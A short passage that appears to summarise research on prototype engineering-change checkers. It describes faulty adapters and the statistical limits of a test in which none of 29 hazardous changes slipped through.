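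Local checking requires an adapter for every engineering program, and a faulty adapter can undermine correct central rules. In the prototypes, one adapter reported that two parts matched even though the records already showed a mismatch, and an audit repeated a misinterpretation of a measurement. In another test, the prototype let none of 29 hazardous changes through. Wang and colleagues say this shows only that it followed its specification on a fixed set of cases. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 percent.
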